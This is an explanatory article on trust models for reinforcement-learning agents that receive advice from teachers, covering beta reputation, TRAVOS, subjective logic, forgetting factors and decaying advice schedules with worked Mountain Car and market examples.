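# Trust models for deciding whether a learning agent should follow a teacher's advice

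## What does it mean for a learning agent to trust a teacher?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program or a robot, learns a task by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards rather than correct answers, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns more. Learning this way takes a lot of experience, but advice from a second agent or a person about what to do can reduce the amount needed. The adviser is called the teacher, and the agent receiving the advice is called the learner (or, in some of the literature, the student). A teacher may be good, bad, or good only in some situations. A trust model is a procedure the learner uses to estimate how good a teacher's advice will be, so that it can decide how far to follow it.

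### Learning from reward

Mountain Car, a standard test problem, illustrates the parts of a learning problem. A car must get from the bottom of a valley to the top of a hill, but its motor is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to roll back and forth to build momentum. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) uses a version in which the *state* is the car's position and velocity, and the three *actions* are to accelerate right, accelerate left, or do neither. The *reward* is −1 at every step, and an attempt, or *episode*, ends at the goal or after 500 steps. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy here reaches the top in the fewest steps. A well-trained agent scores about −150.

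Many algorithms work through *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q-learning, the best-known of these algorithms, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose the car's Q-value for accelerating left is −120. It accelerates left, receives −1, and arrives in a state whose best Q-value is −110. With γ = 1, the new estimate is −111, which is 9 higher than the old one. With α = 0.1, the Q-value rises by 0.9, to −119.1. Over many such corrections, information about the goal spreads backwards to the states that lead to it.

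An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never discover that a neglected action is better, so learning agents also *explore*. Torrey and Taylor's agents took a random action 5% of the time.

A beginner learns this slowly. Until the car first reaches the top, every episode earns a total reward of −500 whatever the agent does, and random pushes seldom produce the right rhythm. Torrey and Taylor's agents needed roughly 100 to 300 episodes to reach their final level, depending on how finely they divided up positions and velocities. That many episodes are easy to run in a simulator, but exploration can damage a robot, as Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues point out in their survey *Agents Teaching Agents* (2020), and in medical treatment a random action may harm a patient.

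### Action advice

Action advice recommends an action for the learner's current state, such as "accelerate left now". Torrey and Taylor favour it because the teacher and learner only need to share a set of actions. They can use different learning algorithms and represent the world differently, and neither needs access to the other's internals. The learner takes the recommended action, observes the reward and learns from it as usual.

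Advice is usually limited because people lose patience, communication links have limits, and too much guidance can hinder a learner that differs greatly from its teacher. Researchers represent this limit as an *advice budget*, the maximum number of recommendations a teacher can give. Torrey and Taylor set the budget at 100 in Mountain Car and 1,000 in Pac-Man, where a well-played game takes about 2,000 steps.

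When a teacher can give advice only a few times, timing matters. Torrey and Taylor measured a state's importance by the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values there. Where the gap is small, the choice of action matters little and advice is wasted. Saving advice for important states generally helped more than using it all at the start, and saving it for states where the learner was about to make a mistake helped more still. But the same gap also measures how much harm a bad recommendation can do, so misplaced trust does the most damage in the states where good advice helps most.

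### Trust and reliance

*Towards Computational Models for Reinforcement Learning in Human-AI teams*, by Frattolillo, Brandizzi and colleagues, cites a count of more than 300 definitions of trust across research fields. *Developing Targeted Communication through a Trust Factor in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Di Rienzo, Frattolillo and colleagues, quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defines trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent expects another to perform a particular action. The agent forms this expectation before it can monitor the action, or regardless of whether it ever could, and the action must affect what the agent itself does. This definition suits a learner taking advice, because the learner must judge a recommendation before it sees the result, and the judgement affects its next move.

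If trust in a teacher is expressed as a probability, it has to measure how good the recommended actions are. Di Rienzo and colleagues scored trust as the share of a partner's actions that an agent predicted correctly. In a grid world where agents gather food together, a cooperative partner scored much higher than one that often acted wrongly, and the agent did better when it relied on the cooperative one. But a teacher that always recommended the worst action would be perfectly predictable, so it could also score highly. A "good" action can mean either the best one available or just a better one than the learner would have picked. These measures can give different results, because a mediocre teacher may seldom name the best action and still improve on a beginner's choice nearly every time.

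Trust in this sense is an estimate, while *reliance* is the decision to act on the advice. That decision also depends on how much risk the agent will accept. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, treat trust as a matter of degree and the decision to rely as all-or-nothing. They include a threshold of acceptable damage, so an agent may refuse an option because the possible loss is too great, however unlikely the loss and however large the gain. A trust of 0.6 might therefore be ample for a simulated car that risks a few wasted steps, but far too low for a real car near a cliff. A beginner whose own choices are no better than chance may sensibly follow a teacher it hardly trusts.

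### Why advice goes wrong

A teacher may lack skill, be dishonest, or have a different goal or body from the learner's. In Mountain Car, all of these can produce the same bad recommendation. Suppose the car is at the bottom of the valley, where it should first back up the opposite slope, and the teacher recommends accelerating towards the goal. An unskilled teacher has not discovered that the car should back up first. A dishonest teacher knows this but conceals it. A teacher with a stronger motor recommends in good faith what works for its own car.

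Suppose that each of these teachers has given good advice 70% of the time. A learner that keeps only a success rate will trust them equally, at 0.7, even though it should expect different things from their next recommendations. The unskilled teacher's errors will tend to cluster in unfamiliar states, and it may improve with practice. The teacher with the strong motor gives bad advice wherever motor power matters and good advice elsewhere, so a learner that has noticed this pattern can use much of its advice with confidence. The dishonest teacher may be accurate when little is at stake and mislead when the stakes are high, so its record is a poor guide to its most important recommendations.

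Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate trust by multiplying the strengths of three beliefs about the trusted agent: that it has the opportunity to do what is needed, that it has the ability, and that it actually will. The last is a product of intention and persistence, and they assume that the factors are independent. If two teachers have full opportunity, one with ability 0.9 and willingness 0.5 and the other with ability 0.5 and willingness 0.9, both score 0.45. The first needs a better incentive or closer supervision, while the second needs training. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that an agent might reasonably rely on one and not the other, even at the same overall probability.

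They direct this against the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that talk of trust adds nothing to the calculation of risk. They concede that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. His case is strong for a single choice, since the expected reward from following a recommendation depends on how likely it is to be good and on the stakes, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. But a learner makes thousands of choices, many in states where it has no record of the teacher, and in those states it needs some idea of *why* earlier advice failed.

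However, the formula does not fit advice perfectly. Castelfranchi and Falcone have delegation in mind, where the trusted agent carries out the action itself, but a learner that takes advice acts with its own motor. A teacher can be able, willing and well placed and still recommend something that only a car with a stronger motor can do, so trust in a teacher also has to cover the fit between teacher and learner.

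### From agent markets to advice

Computational models of trust arose in open systems, which are networks where software agents with different owners can join and trade services with strangers. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, called trust "a fundamental concern in large-scale open distributed systems". Such models usually turn records of past dealings into a number, though this choice was contentious. In *Can We See It?*, Marsh recalls adopting a number so that computers could use trust at all, while doubting that trust is really a probability. A customer in such a market depends on the supplier for the service, whereas a learning agent can compare a teacher's advice with its own estimates, which steadily improve.

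Early work on advice between learners, in the 1990s, mostly left trust out. Learners watched their peers, pooled experience or asked an expert. *On Learning by Exchanging Advice* (Nunes and Oliveira, 2002) let learners advise one another while all of them were still improving. Each controlled the traffic lights at a separate simulated junction and used a different learning algorithm. At the start of every training period, the learners announced their best average scores so far. When a learner's current score fell below about 80% of the best announced score, it described its traffic to the learner with that best score and trained on the reply as if it were correct.

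The agents usually improved quickly to near the best agent's level, then improved little afterwards. Nunes and Oliveira also found a failure they called ill advice. Some agents, through a lucky start, had never met very heavy traffic. Because they had high scores, others consulted them about traffic jams and received harmful advice. Some agents gave advice about states they had never visited. Nunes and Oliveira concluded that blind reliance on advice could hinder learning "sometimes beyond recovery". They proposed using learned trust to filter advice, preferably with a separate estimate for each pairing of adviser and situation.

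Nunes and Oliveira (2003) developed the idea further in *Exchanging Advice and Learning to Trust*, and Oliveira and Nunes (2005) described the method in full in *Learning by Exchanging Advice*. By then they had found that the best performer was not always the best adviser, most often because the same action had different effects in the two agents' local environments. A learner in their traffic simulation therefore compared the reward an adviser had announced for an action with the reward it actually received, and used a running average of these comparisons as its trust in that adviser. To choose an adviser for a whole training period, it multiplied its trust in each adviser by the average reward of that adviser's advice, and gave lower scores to agents with a different role. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) later found in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a teacher's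 average score is an incomplete guide even in Pac-Man, where the variability of the score relative to its mean also matters.

In the 2005 experiments, advice mainly helped the weaker learners. Oliveira and Nunes also tested a pursuit game, with a simpler rule that raised trust slightly after good periods and lowered it slightly after bad ones. On a small grid, the best team of the weaker type of learner scored 29% higher when it could consult a mixed group, while the best team of the stronger type scored about the same. On a larger grid, the other type was weaker, and again the weaker type gained (15%) and the stronger one did not. Advice could also hurt strong learners by leading them to settle too early on a decent solution instead of continuing to search for a better one. The experiments do not show how much of the benefit came from trust, because they compared agents that exchanged advice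 with agents that did not, and never tested advice without trust.

In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, the learner always followed the teacher's advice, treating it as "a particularly lucky form of exploration", so it never had to decide whether to trust the teacher. The teacher had already mastered the task and chose when to advise. None of the teachers harmed their learners. In Pac-Man, teachers of a type that averaged 2,600 points even helped learners of a type that could reach 3,800, provided the advice was given when the learners were making mistakes, and the learners went on to outscore them. But the conditions made obedience safer than it might be elsewhere. The teachers were honest and competent, and had the same rewards and available moves as their learners. The advice soon ran out, after which the learner could correct anything it had wrongly learned through its own experience.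 A lost game could also be restarted, whereas a mistake in the real world may be impossible to undo.

Even when the learner obeyed the teacher, its own estimates still mattered. Torrey and Taylor found that advice worked much better when the learner's initial Q-values were pessimistic. With optimistic values, the learner tried new actions and was slow to repeat those the teacher had recommended.

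In 2020, Da Silva and colleagues reported that most work on agents teaching agents still assumed the instructions were reliable. They considered this an open problem and suggested a trust framework as one possible solution.

Each time a teacher gives advice, the learner must decide whether to follow it. Suppose the learner's Q-values are −130 for accelerating right and −138 for accelerating left, and a teacher in whom its trust is 0.7 recommends left. The learner estimates that following the advice will take eight more steps, but that estimate may be based on two visits to the state or two thousand, and the trust value on three past recommendations or three hundred. The learner also can't compare the two numbers directly, because trust is a probability and the difference in Q-values is an amount of reward. To compare them, it needs some assumption about how much reward a good recommendation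 is worth.

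## How can an agent turn past outcomes and other agents' reports into a degree of trust?

A trust model has to record both an estimate and how much evidence supports it. The beta model does this with two running totals. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) developed it in *The Beta Reputation System* for online markets, where a buyer wants to know whether a seller will deliver. In our case, the learner is the buyer, the teacher is the seller, and a good recommendation corresponds to a delivered order. Suppose for now that the learner can always tell afterwards whether a recommendation was good.

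### The beta model

The model assumes that the teacher gives good advice with some fixed probability p, which the learner does not know. Before any evidence, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each good outcome makes high values of p more plausible and each bad outcome makes low ones more plausible. If the learner updates by Bayes' rule, its beliefs about p always form a *beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to

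p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1)

The numbers α and β both start at 1. A good outcome adds 1 to α and a bad outcome adds 1 to β. Trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β)

After 8 good and 2 bad recommendations, the learner's belief is Beta(9, 3), and its trust is 9/12, or 0.75. This is lower than the plain success rate of 0.8 because the starting values act like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. They matter most when evidence is scarce. After a single good recommendation, the success rate is 100% but trust is only 2/3. After 80 good and 20 bad recommendations, trust is 81/102, or 0.79, and the starting values have little effect.

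Jøsang and Ismail let a partly satisfactory deal add, say, 0.5 to each total. They also make the amount added depend on the deal's value, so that a seller cannot build a reputation through low-value deals alone. A learner could likewise give more weight to advice in states where a lot is at stake.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies the trust model to language-model agents that negotiate with one another. A language model reads the public transcript and counts the positive and negative events, and ordinary code does the arithmetic.

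### Confidence

Increasing the number of outcomes from 10 to 100 raised trust only from 0.75 to 0.79, but it should make the learner much more confident in the estimate. In *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, Teacy (2006) compares an agent that has 20 successes and 20 failures with one that has 2 of each. Trust is exactly 0.5 for both, although the first record contains ten times as much evidence.

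TRAVOS, a trust model for networks of software agents with different owners, therefore calculates confidence separately. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, define it as the probability that the true value of p lies within a margin ε of the trust value τ:

γ = ∫ f(p) dp, from τ − ε to τ + ε

Here f is the beta density, scaled so that the total area under it is 1. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is 0.20 before any evidence, 0.58 after 8 good and 2 bad outcomes, and 0.99 after 80 good and 20 bad. Confidence also depends on how much the outcomes agree. It is 0.51 after 5 good and 5 bad outcomes, but 0.89 after 10 good ones. Wang and Singh argue in *Evidence-Based Trust* that a measure of certainty should rise with the amount of evidence and fall with the conflict in it.

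Older models often used hand-designed formulas instead. In REGRET, a 2001 model that Teacy reviews, the reliability of a trust value rises along a sine curve until the number of observations reaches a threshold, after which the agent treats its knowledge as complete. Teacy objects that nobody knows where to set the threshold. TRAVOS still needs a margin, but that margin has a clear meaning because it is the largest error the agent can tolerate.

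An agent that uses TRAVOS asks others about a trading partner only when its own confidence is below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.95, a learner with 10 outcomes would ask and a learner with 100 would not. Teacy and colleagues reason that an agent with plenty of first-hand experience gains little accuracy from other opinions, and that the effort of communicating and the risk of bad information may outweigh the gain. But the rule does not consider the decision the agent is about to make. A beginner that chooses no better than chance might follow a teacher whether p is 0.65 or 0.85, so more reports would not change what it does.

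### Adding up reports

Suppose other learners have taken advice from the same teacher, and each reports how often the advice was good or bad. The simplest way to use these reports is to add them to the learner's own totals. If the learner has seen 3 good recommendations and 1 bad one, and one reporter reports 8 good and 2 bad while another reports 20 good and 10 bad, the totals are 31 good and 13 bad. Trust is then (31 + 1)/(31 + 13 + 2) = 32/46, or 0.70.

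Adding the reporters' counts together gives a long record more influence than a short one. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes another method, a weighted average of the reporters' trust values, which depends on good weights. If one reporter has seen a single good recommendation and another has seen 80 good and 20 bad, an average with equal weights gives a trust value of 0.73, while the pooled counts give 0.80.

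Teacy and colleagues show that pooling reports gives the same trust and confidence as if the learner had observed everything itself, if two conditions hold. One is *common behaviour*: the teacher must treat every learner alike. A supplier may break this condition by putting more effort into a favoured customer. A teacher can also break it without favouritism. For example, a teacher with a strong motor gives good advice to cars with strong motors and bad advice to cars with weak ones.

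The other condition is *truth telling*. Reporters may praise a partner they work closely with or disparage a competitor. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

Pooling reports also assumes that all agents use the same criterion to separate success from failure, and that their reports are independent. If two learners both pass on what they heard from a third, the same outcomes are counted twice.

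Pooling also lets a dishonest reporter gain influence by inventing large numbers. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, the existing evidence has α = 540 and β = 280, which gives a trust of 0.66. Adding a report with α = 200 and β = 200 lowers trust to 0.61. A report with α = 5,000 and β = 5,000 has the same mean of 0.5, but it lowers trust to 0.51, leaving the earlier evidence with almost no effect.

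### Judging the reporters

TRAVOS deals with unreliable reports in two steps. It first estimates how accurate the reporter is by checking what happened after its earlier reports. Suppose the reporter now claims 700 good and 300 bad outcomes, which gives an expected value of 0.70. TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins. With five bins of width 0.2, this report falls in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. The agent finds every past case in which this reporter's opinion of any party fell in that bin and the agent then dealt with that party. It counts the good and bad outcomes of those dealings and forms a new beta distribution from them. The reporter's accuracy, ρ, is the share of this distribution that lies inside the bin.

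The next step shrinks the report towards ignorance, which here means the uniform distribution, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.289. If the report has mean E and standard deviation σ, the adjusted values are:

E′ = 0.5 + ρ (E − 0.5)

σ′ = 0.289 + ρ (σ − 0.289)

TRAVOS then converts E′ and σ′ back into counts of good and bad outcomes and adds them to the total. The formulas give the following results for the reporter that claims 1,000 observations.

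| What followed the reporter's earlier reports in the same bin | Accuracy ρ | Observations that count, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No dealings yet | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 7 good, 3 bad | 0.54 | 9 |
| 70 good, 30 bad | 0.97 | about 430 |

TRAVOS therefore gives almost no weight to an unknown reporter, however large the numbers it reports, and even a reporter with a good record loses most of its weight until that record is long. If a reporter's opinions don't match what the learner later experiences, TRAVOS discounts them, whether the reporter lied or the teacher suits that reporter better.

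The bins can make an honest reporter look unreliable. A teacher whose true rate is exactly 0.8 sits on the edge of a bin, so a perfectly honest reporter who deals only with such teachers would keep an estimated accuracy near 0.5 however long its record. TRAVOS also ignores a reporter that always states the opposite of the truth, although its reports are quite informative to anyone who has noticed the pattern and can reverse them.

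Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska's 2004 extension of the Beta Reputation System (BRS) compares the reports with one another and discards those that deviate too far from the majority. This needs no history with the reporters, so it works from the start, but it fails when most of them are dishonest. Teacy and colleagues give the example of a newcomer with whom no honest agent has yet dealt, so the only agents offering opinions are those with a reason to lie.

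Many early models had no defence against false reports. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) compared 25 models, eleven of which assumed that reporters do not cheat.

### TRAVOS against the Beta Reputation System

Teacy and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulated market with 101 providers, whose true reliabilities ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A consumer with no experience of its own had to estimate every provider's reliability from the reports of 20 sources. Accurate sources reported their records unchanged, noisy sources added random error, and lying sources reported the opposite, such as 0.1 for a reliability of 0.9. The researchers tested populations in which all, half or none of the sources were accurate, ran 50 independent episodes for each setting, and measured the average distance between the estimated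 and true reliabilities. Their benchmark was a consumer that always guesses 0.5, which gives an average error of 0.25 with these providers.

When half of the sources lied, both methods beat the constant guess. TRAVOS did at least as well as BRS throughout, and it improved as the consumer gained experience of the sources. BRS doesn't learn from past reports, so its performance stayed the same. When all 20 sources lied, both methods did worse than always guessing 0.5, though TRAVOS came closer to that baseline. The bins probably explain part of its shortfall. If a liar reports a reliability of 0.45 as 0.55, both values fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, so TRAVOS treats its reports on mediocre providers as accurate.

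BRS's one advantage was slightly higher accuracy when every source was noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past dealings with each. The noise averaged out to zero, so discarding the extreme reports worked well.

In another test, the consumer also had first-hand experience of the providers. When half of the sources lied and the consumer had only ten past dealings with each source, a consumer that used reports was for a time less accurate than one that ignored them. The effect disappeared with 20 dealings per source. A learner that uses reports before it knows how reliable its reporters are can therefore do worse than one that ignores them, and a learner with few teachers may never collect 20 checks on each reporter. The simulation also favoured TRAVOS because the providers never changed.

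### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

*Subjective logic*, a formalism that Jøsang developed, writes the evidence in another way. Its basic unit is an *opinion*, made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which always sum to 1. With r good and s bad outcomes:

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

For 8 good and 2 bad outcomes, belief (b) is 0.67, disbelief (d) is 0.17 and uncertainty (u) is 0.17. For 80 good and 20 bad outcomes, uncertainty falls to 0.02. These three values distinguish an unknown teacher (b = 0, d = 0, u = 1) from one with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes (b = 0.49, d = 0.49, u = 0.02), whereas a single trust value would be 0.5 for both.

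Later versions add a *base rate* a, which *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines as the probability one would assign without any committed belief. Trust then equals b + a·u. With a base rate of 0.5, the 8-and-2 teacher gets 0.75, as in the beta model. If the learner knows that 90% of the teachers in its environment are good, it can set a to 0.9, and the same record gives 0.82. The 2 in the formulas can also be changed, and a larger value makes uncertainty fall more slowly as evidence comes in.

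The notation's main attraction is its fixed rules for combining opinions, including one for second-hand advice. Jøsang and Ismail discount a report by multiplying the reporter's belief and disbelief about the teacher by the learner's belief in the reporter, and they assign the remainder to uncertainty. Suppose 3 of a reporter's earlier reports proved good and 1 proved bad, so that the learner's belief in the reporter is 0.5. A report of 8 good and 2 bad outcomes then becomes a belief of 0.33, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.58, equivalent to about 1.4 observations instead of 10. Distrust of the reporter thus makes the learner less certain about the teacher without making it think worse of the teacher.

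Discounting also limits the effect of exaggeration. With a belief of 0.5 in the reporter, a report of 10,000 outcomes counts for no more than two outcomes. But the result depends on what the learner's belief in the reporter measures. In Jøsang and Ismail's market, a central server weights each participant's feedback by that participant's reputation as a trader, and a reliable trader may be a poor or dishonest witness. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping separate beta distributions for an agent's direct experience of another agent's work, the other agent's credibility as a witness, and the final reputation.

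Reinforcement learning has begun to use these opinions too. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), an adviser rates moves on a scale of, for instance, five values, and the software converts each rating into belief and disbelief. Uncertainty can grow with the adviser's distance from the place it is describing. The software then merges the opinions with the learner's policy. Because uncertainty comes from the adviser's situation, the method gives a usable value before the adviser has any track record. However, a confident adviser that is always wrong would keep its influence unless something else lowered it.

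### Sources that change

The beta model assumes that p never changes, but p can change when the teacher is itself learning or its environment shifts. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a *forgetting factor* λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the learner multiplies its old counts by λ, so an outcome n steps old has weight λⁿ.

*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) works through an example with λ = 0.5. After five good outcomes in a row, trust is 0.86 without forgetting and 0.75 with it. One bad outcome then lowers trust to 0.75 without forgetting, but to just under 0.5 with it. This quick reaction helps if the source's behaviour has really changed, but if the failure was a fluke, the learner has thrown away good evidence.

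A milder forgetting factor gives a better balance. Jøsang and Ismail consider a seller that earns 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, trust falls back to 0.5 only after all 25 bad ratings. With λ = 0.9, it drops below 0.5 after seven bad ratings and reaches 0.14 after all 25.

Giving older outcomes less weight limits how confident a learner can become. The weights 1, λ, λ², … never add up to more than 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9. A learner with this factor has the equivalent of at most ten observations, even after following a teacher for years, and its trust can never exceed 11/12. The trust scores in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* stay between 1/12 and 11/12 for this reason. The limit also interferes with TRAVOS's rule for asking others. With a margin of 0.1, confidence cannot exceed 0.89 even if all the advice has been good, so a learner that required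 0.95 would never stop asking.

Choosing λ is mostly guesswork. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a suggestion to set it to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which the source stays the same, but note that nobody has offered a way to estimate m. They prefer to model changes in the source explicitly, as switches between hidden states.

For some sources, the learner can know when a change occurs. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) considers networks in which a provider may replace the model behind a service without changing how it advertises the service. It proposes discarding the earlier evidence whenever there is a new version and checking the service again. When the teacher is software, this is better than steadily discounting old evidence, as long as the teacher's owner announces the update or the learner can detect it. However, it discards a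 lot of useful evidence, since most updates probably leave most of the teacher's advice as good as before.

A plain moving average also favours recent outcomes. One score in *MiniRep* (2026), which weights the agents in a debate by reputation, is 0.85 times the old score plus 0.15 times the latest result. Such a score adapts quickly, but it doesn't include the amount of evidence behind it, so a learner can't tell from the score how far to rely on it.

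### Is trust more than a frequency?

All of these methods reduce a teacher to a record of successes and failures. Castelfranchi and Falcone object that a probability is only the result of a set of beliefs about someone. These include beliefs that the other agent is able, willing and persistent, that it knows it can do the task, and that the trusting agent needs its help or at least does better with it. They give the example of an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not the probability of an assault, and has no interest in the colour of the boy's car. They argue that a theory of trust should explain why some information matters and other information does not. In a later handbook chapter, *Trust*, they still insist on a definition that does not reduce trust to one simple thing.

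Teacy replies that an agent usually cannot see willingness and capability and has to infer them from behaviour. From behaviour alone, it cannot tell whether a partner failed because it wanted to or because it could not do otherwise, so the best it can do is estimate the uncertainty in the behaviour directly. Teacy notes that Falcone and colleagues later built a working model that used fuzzy logic to derive trust from other beliefs, but this leaves open where those beliefs come from. Wang and Singh accept Castelfranchi and Falcone's intuitions but deliberately study only the probabilities, for parties whose quality is fairly stable, such as an airline that treats all its economy passengers alike. Most of the field made the same choice. Of the 25 models in Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's comparison, 21 are purely numerical.

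Teacy's reply holds for a learner that sees only a string of good and bad outcomes. But a learner also knows in which state it received each piece of advice and how much was at stake, so it can split the record. Suppose a teacher has given good advice 70 times out of 100. If 68 of those came in 70 low-stakes states and 2 in 30 high-stakes states, separate beta models give trust values of 0.96 and 0.09. The learner cannot prove that the teacher is dishonest, since high-stakes states may be harder, but it knows not to follow the teacher's advice in them. The TRAVOS paper recommends the same kind of separation for different types of contract. Each split leaves less evidence in each part, though, and a learner in a state unlike any before has no record to consult. It can then rely only on a belief about why the teacher fails, such as that the teacher's own car has a stronger motor, and it has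 to get that belief from somewhere other than the counts.

### What counts as good advice?

In TRAVOS, an interaction succeeds if the other party fulfils its contract. If a supplier promised delivery by Friday, both sides can usually agree on whether it delivered on time. A teacher that recommends accelerating left makes no such promise, so the learner must supply its own test of success, and every obvious test has a flaw.

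A learner can update its trust in a teacher from the rewards it receives after following advice, as Oliveira and Nunes did with traffic lights, but it needs many comparisons to distinguish good advice from luck. In Mountain Car, for example, every step earns −1 whether the action was good or bad. The effect of a recommendation appears only in the length of the episode, which also depends on about 150 other actions.

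A fairer test is whether the advice was better than what the learner would have done by itself. To apply it, the learner needs to know how its own choice would have turned out. It can try both options from the same state in a simulator, but usually not on a physical robot. Advice also becomes less likely to pass this test as the learner improves. Advice that improves on a beginner's choice nine times out of ten may improve on an expert's only once in ten, so the learner's old records go out of date even if the teacher has not changed.

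Recent systems for language-model agents differ in what they count as a success. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), where agents jointly maintain a knowledge base, an agent succeeds when the others accept its contribution or when its vote matches the final decision. This rewards agreement, so an agent that is right when the majority is wrong loses reputation. *MDForge* (2026), a system that designs molecular simulations, has each expert vote before a run and counts a success if the vote matches the outcome. This is closer to a test against reality, although an aggregator that weights the experts by these same reliability scores assigns the outcome label. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* gives its language models a written guide to what counts, which gives no credit for polite language or repeated demands alone.

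A yes-or-no count also ignores how good or bad each outcome was. A teacher whose advice saves one step nine times and then sends the car over a cliff has a success rate of 90%. Teacy and colleagues concede that a binary outcome is a simplification, and Teacy's thesis extends the model to outcomes on a continuous scale, such as delivery times. Jøsang and Ismail's weights also help, but only if the learner knows how much was at stake.

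The learner also gets evidence only from advice it follows. A buyer who avoids a seller can still hear how other buyers fared. But if a learner has no such reports and stops following a teacher after a few early failures, its trust will stay low because it won't find out that the teacher has improved or that the failures were bad luck.

The learner could avoid this problem by grading advice with its own Q-values, which cover actions it did not take. But if its Q-values are −130 for accelerating right and −138 for accelerating left, it will grade advice to accelerate left as bad before the car has moved. If those values come from two visits to the state, the learner lowers its trust in the teacher because of its own inexperience.

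## How can a learner weigh one teacher's advice against its own experience?

Suppose again that the learner in Mountain Car has Q-values of −130 for accelerating right and −138 for accelerating left, and that a teacher recommends left. The learner could follow advice on a schedule, follow it only in states where its own estimates are uncertain, check it against its Q-values, or convert its Q-values and the advice into probabilities and multiply them. Each rule needs different information and fails in different circumstances.

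### Following advice less and less

A beginner's policy is poor and usually improves, so it makes sense to follow a teacher often at first and seldom later. Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea, ADMIRAL-DM, for several learners acting in the same environment. Each learner starts with a probability ε′ of following advice and a probability ε of exploring. At every step, it does the following:

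1. With probability ε′, it takes the action that the teacher recommends.
2. With probability ε, it takes a random action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q-value.
4. It observes the reward and the next state, and updates its Q-value.

After each episode, both probabilities fall by a fixed amount, so that they are close to zero by the end of training.

The learner can end up with correct Q-values only because the advice fades. ADMIRAL-DM uses a different update from Q-learning:

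Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the learner takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best one available. If the teacher chooses some of these actions, its mistakes affect the Q-values. Suppose the best action in the next state is worth −110 and the teacher recommends one worth −150. A learner that follows the teacher 40% of the time, and otherwise acts on its own Q-values, will value the next state at −126 on average, so it will undervalue the action that led there. As ε′ approaches zero, so does this error, and later experience gradually replaces the distorted estimates.

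Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues prove that the Q-values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The proof holds for any teacher, even an adversary, because the learner eventually stops following the teacher. It requires the learners to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the agents' choices in each state to have a special kind of equilibrium, such as one that is best for every agent at once. The researchers concede that this last assumption is strong, although their learners converged in practice without it. The proof covers only the eventual result, so a learner with a bad teacher could still lose a lot of reward along the way.

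Trust in the teacher enters this method only through the starting value of ε′. The researchers suggest setting it in a separate trial phase, by comparing the learner's score under this teacher with its score under a random one:

ε′ = (score − random score) / (highest possible score − random score)

In a small maze where the highest possible score was 3,800, the best of four teachers led to a score of 3,560 and the random teacher to 930. The formula gives 0.92, which the researchers rounded up to 1. The second-best teacher led to a score of 1,700 and got a starting probability of 0.3. Such a trial takes a long time. In the maze it took 2,000 episodes, as many as the training that followed. In Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up, it took 100,000 games, twice as many as the training. But the trial is optional, and a rough guess at ε′ can also work because the learner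 keeps learning from its own rewards.

With a starting value of 0.8, ADMIRAL-DM learners beat three rival algorithms at Pommerman after the advice had stopped. Part of their advantage came from tracking their opponents' actions, which the rivals did not do. In a pursuit game, the learners also outperformed the teacher whose advice they had used.

A timetable is weak because it depends on elapsed time rather than evidence. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) point out in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can become self-reliant too early and waste good advice, or too late and keep following bad advice. A timetable also treats all states alike, so late in training the learner is as unlikely to take advice in a state it has never seen as in one it knows well.

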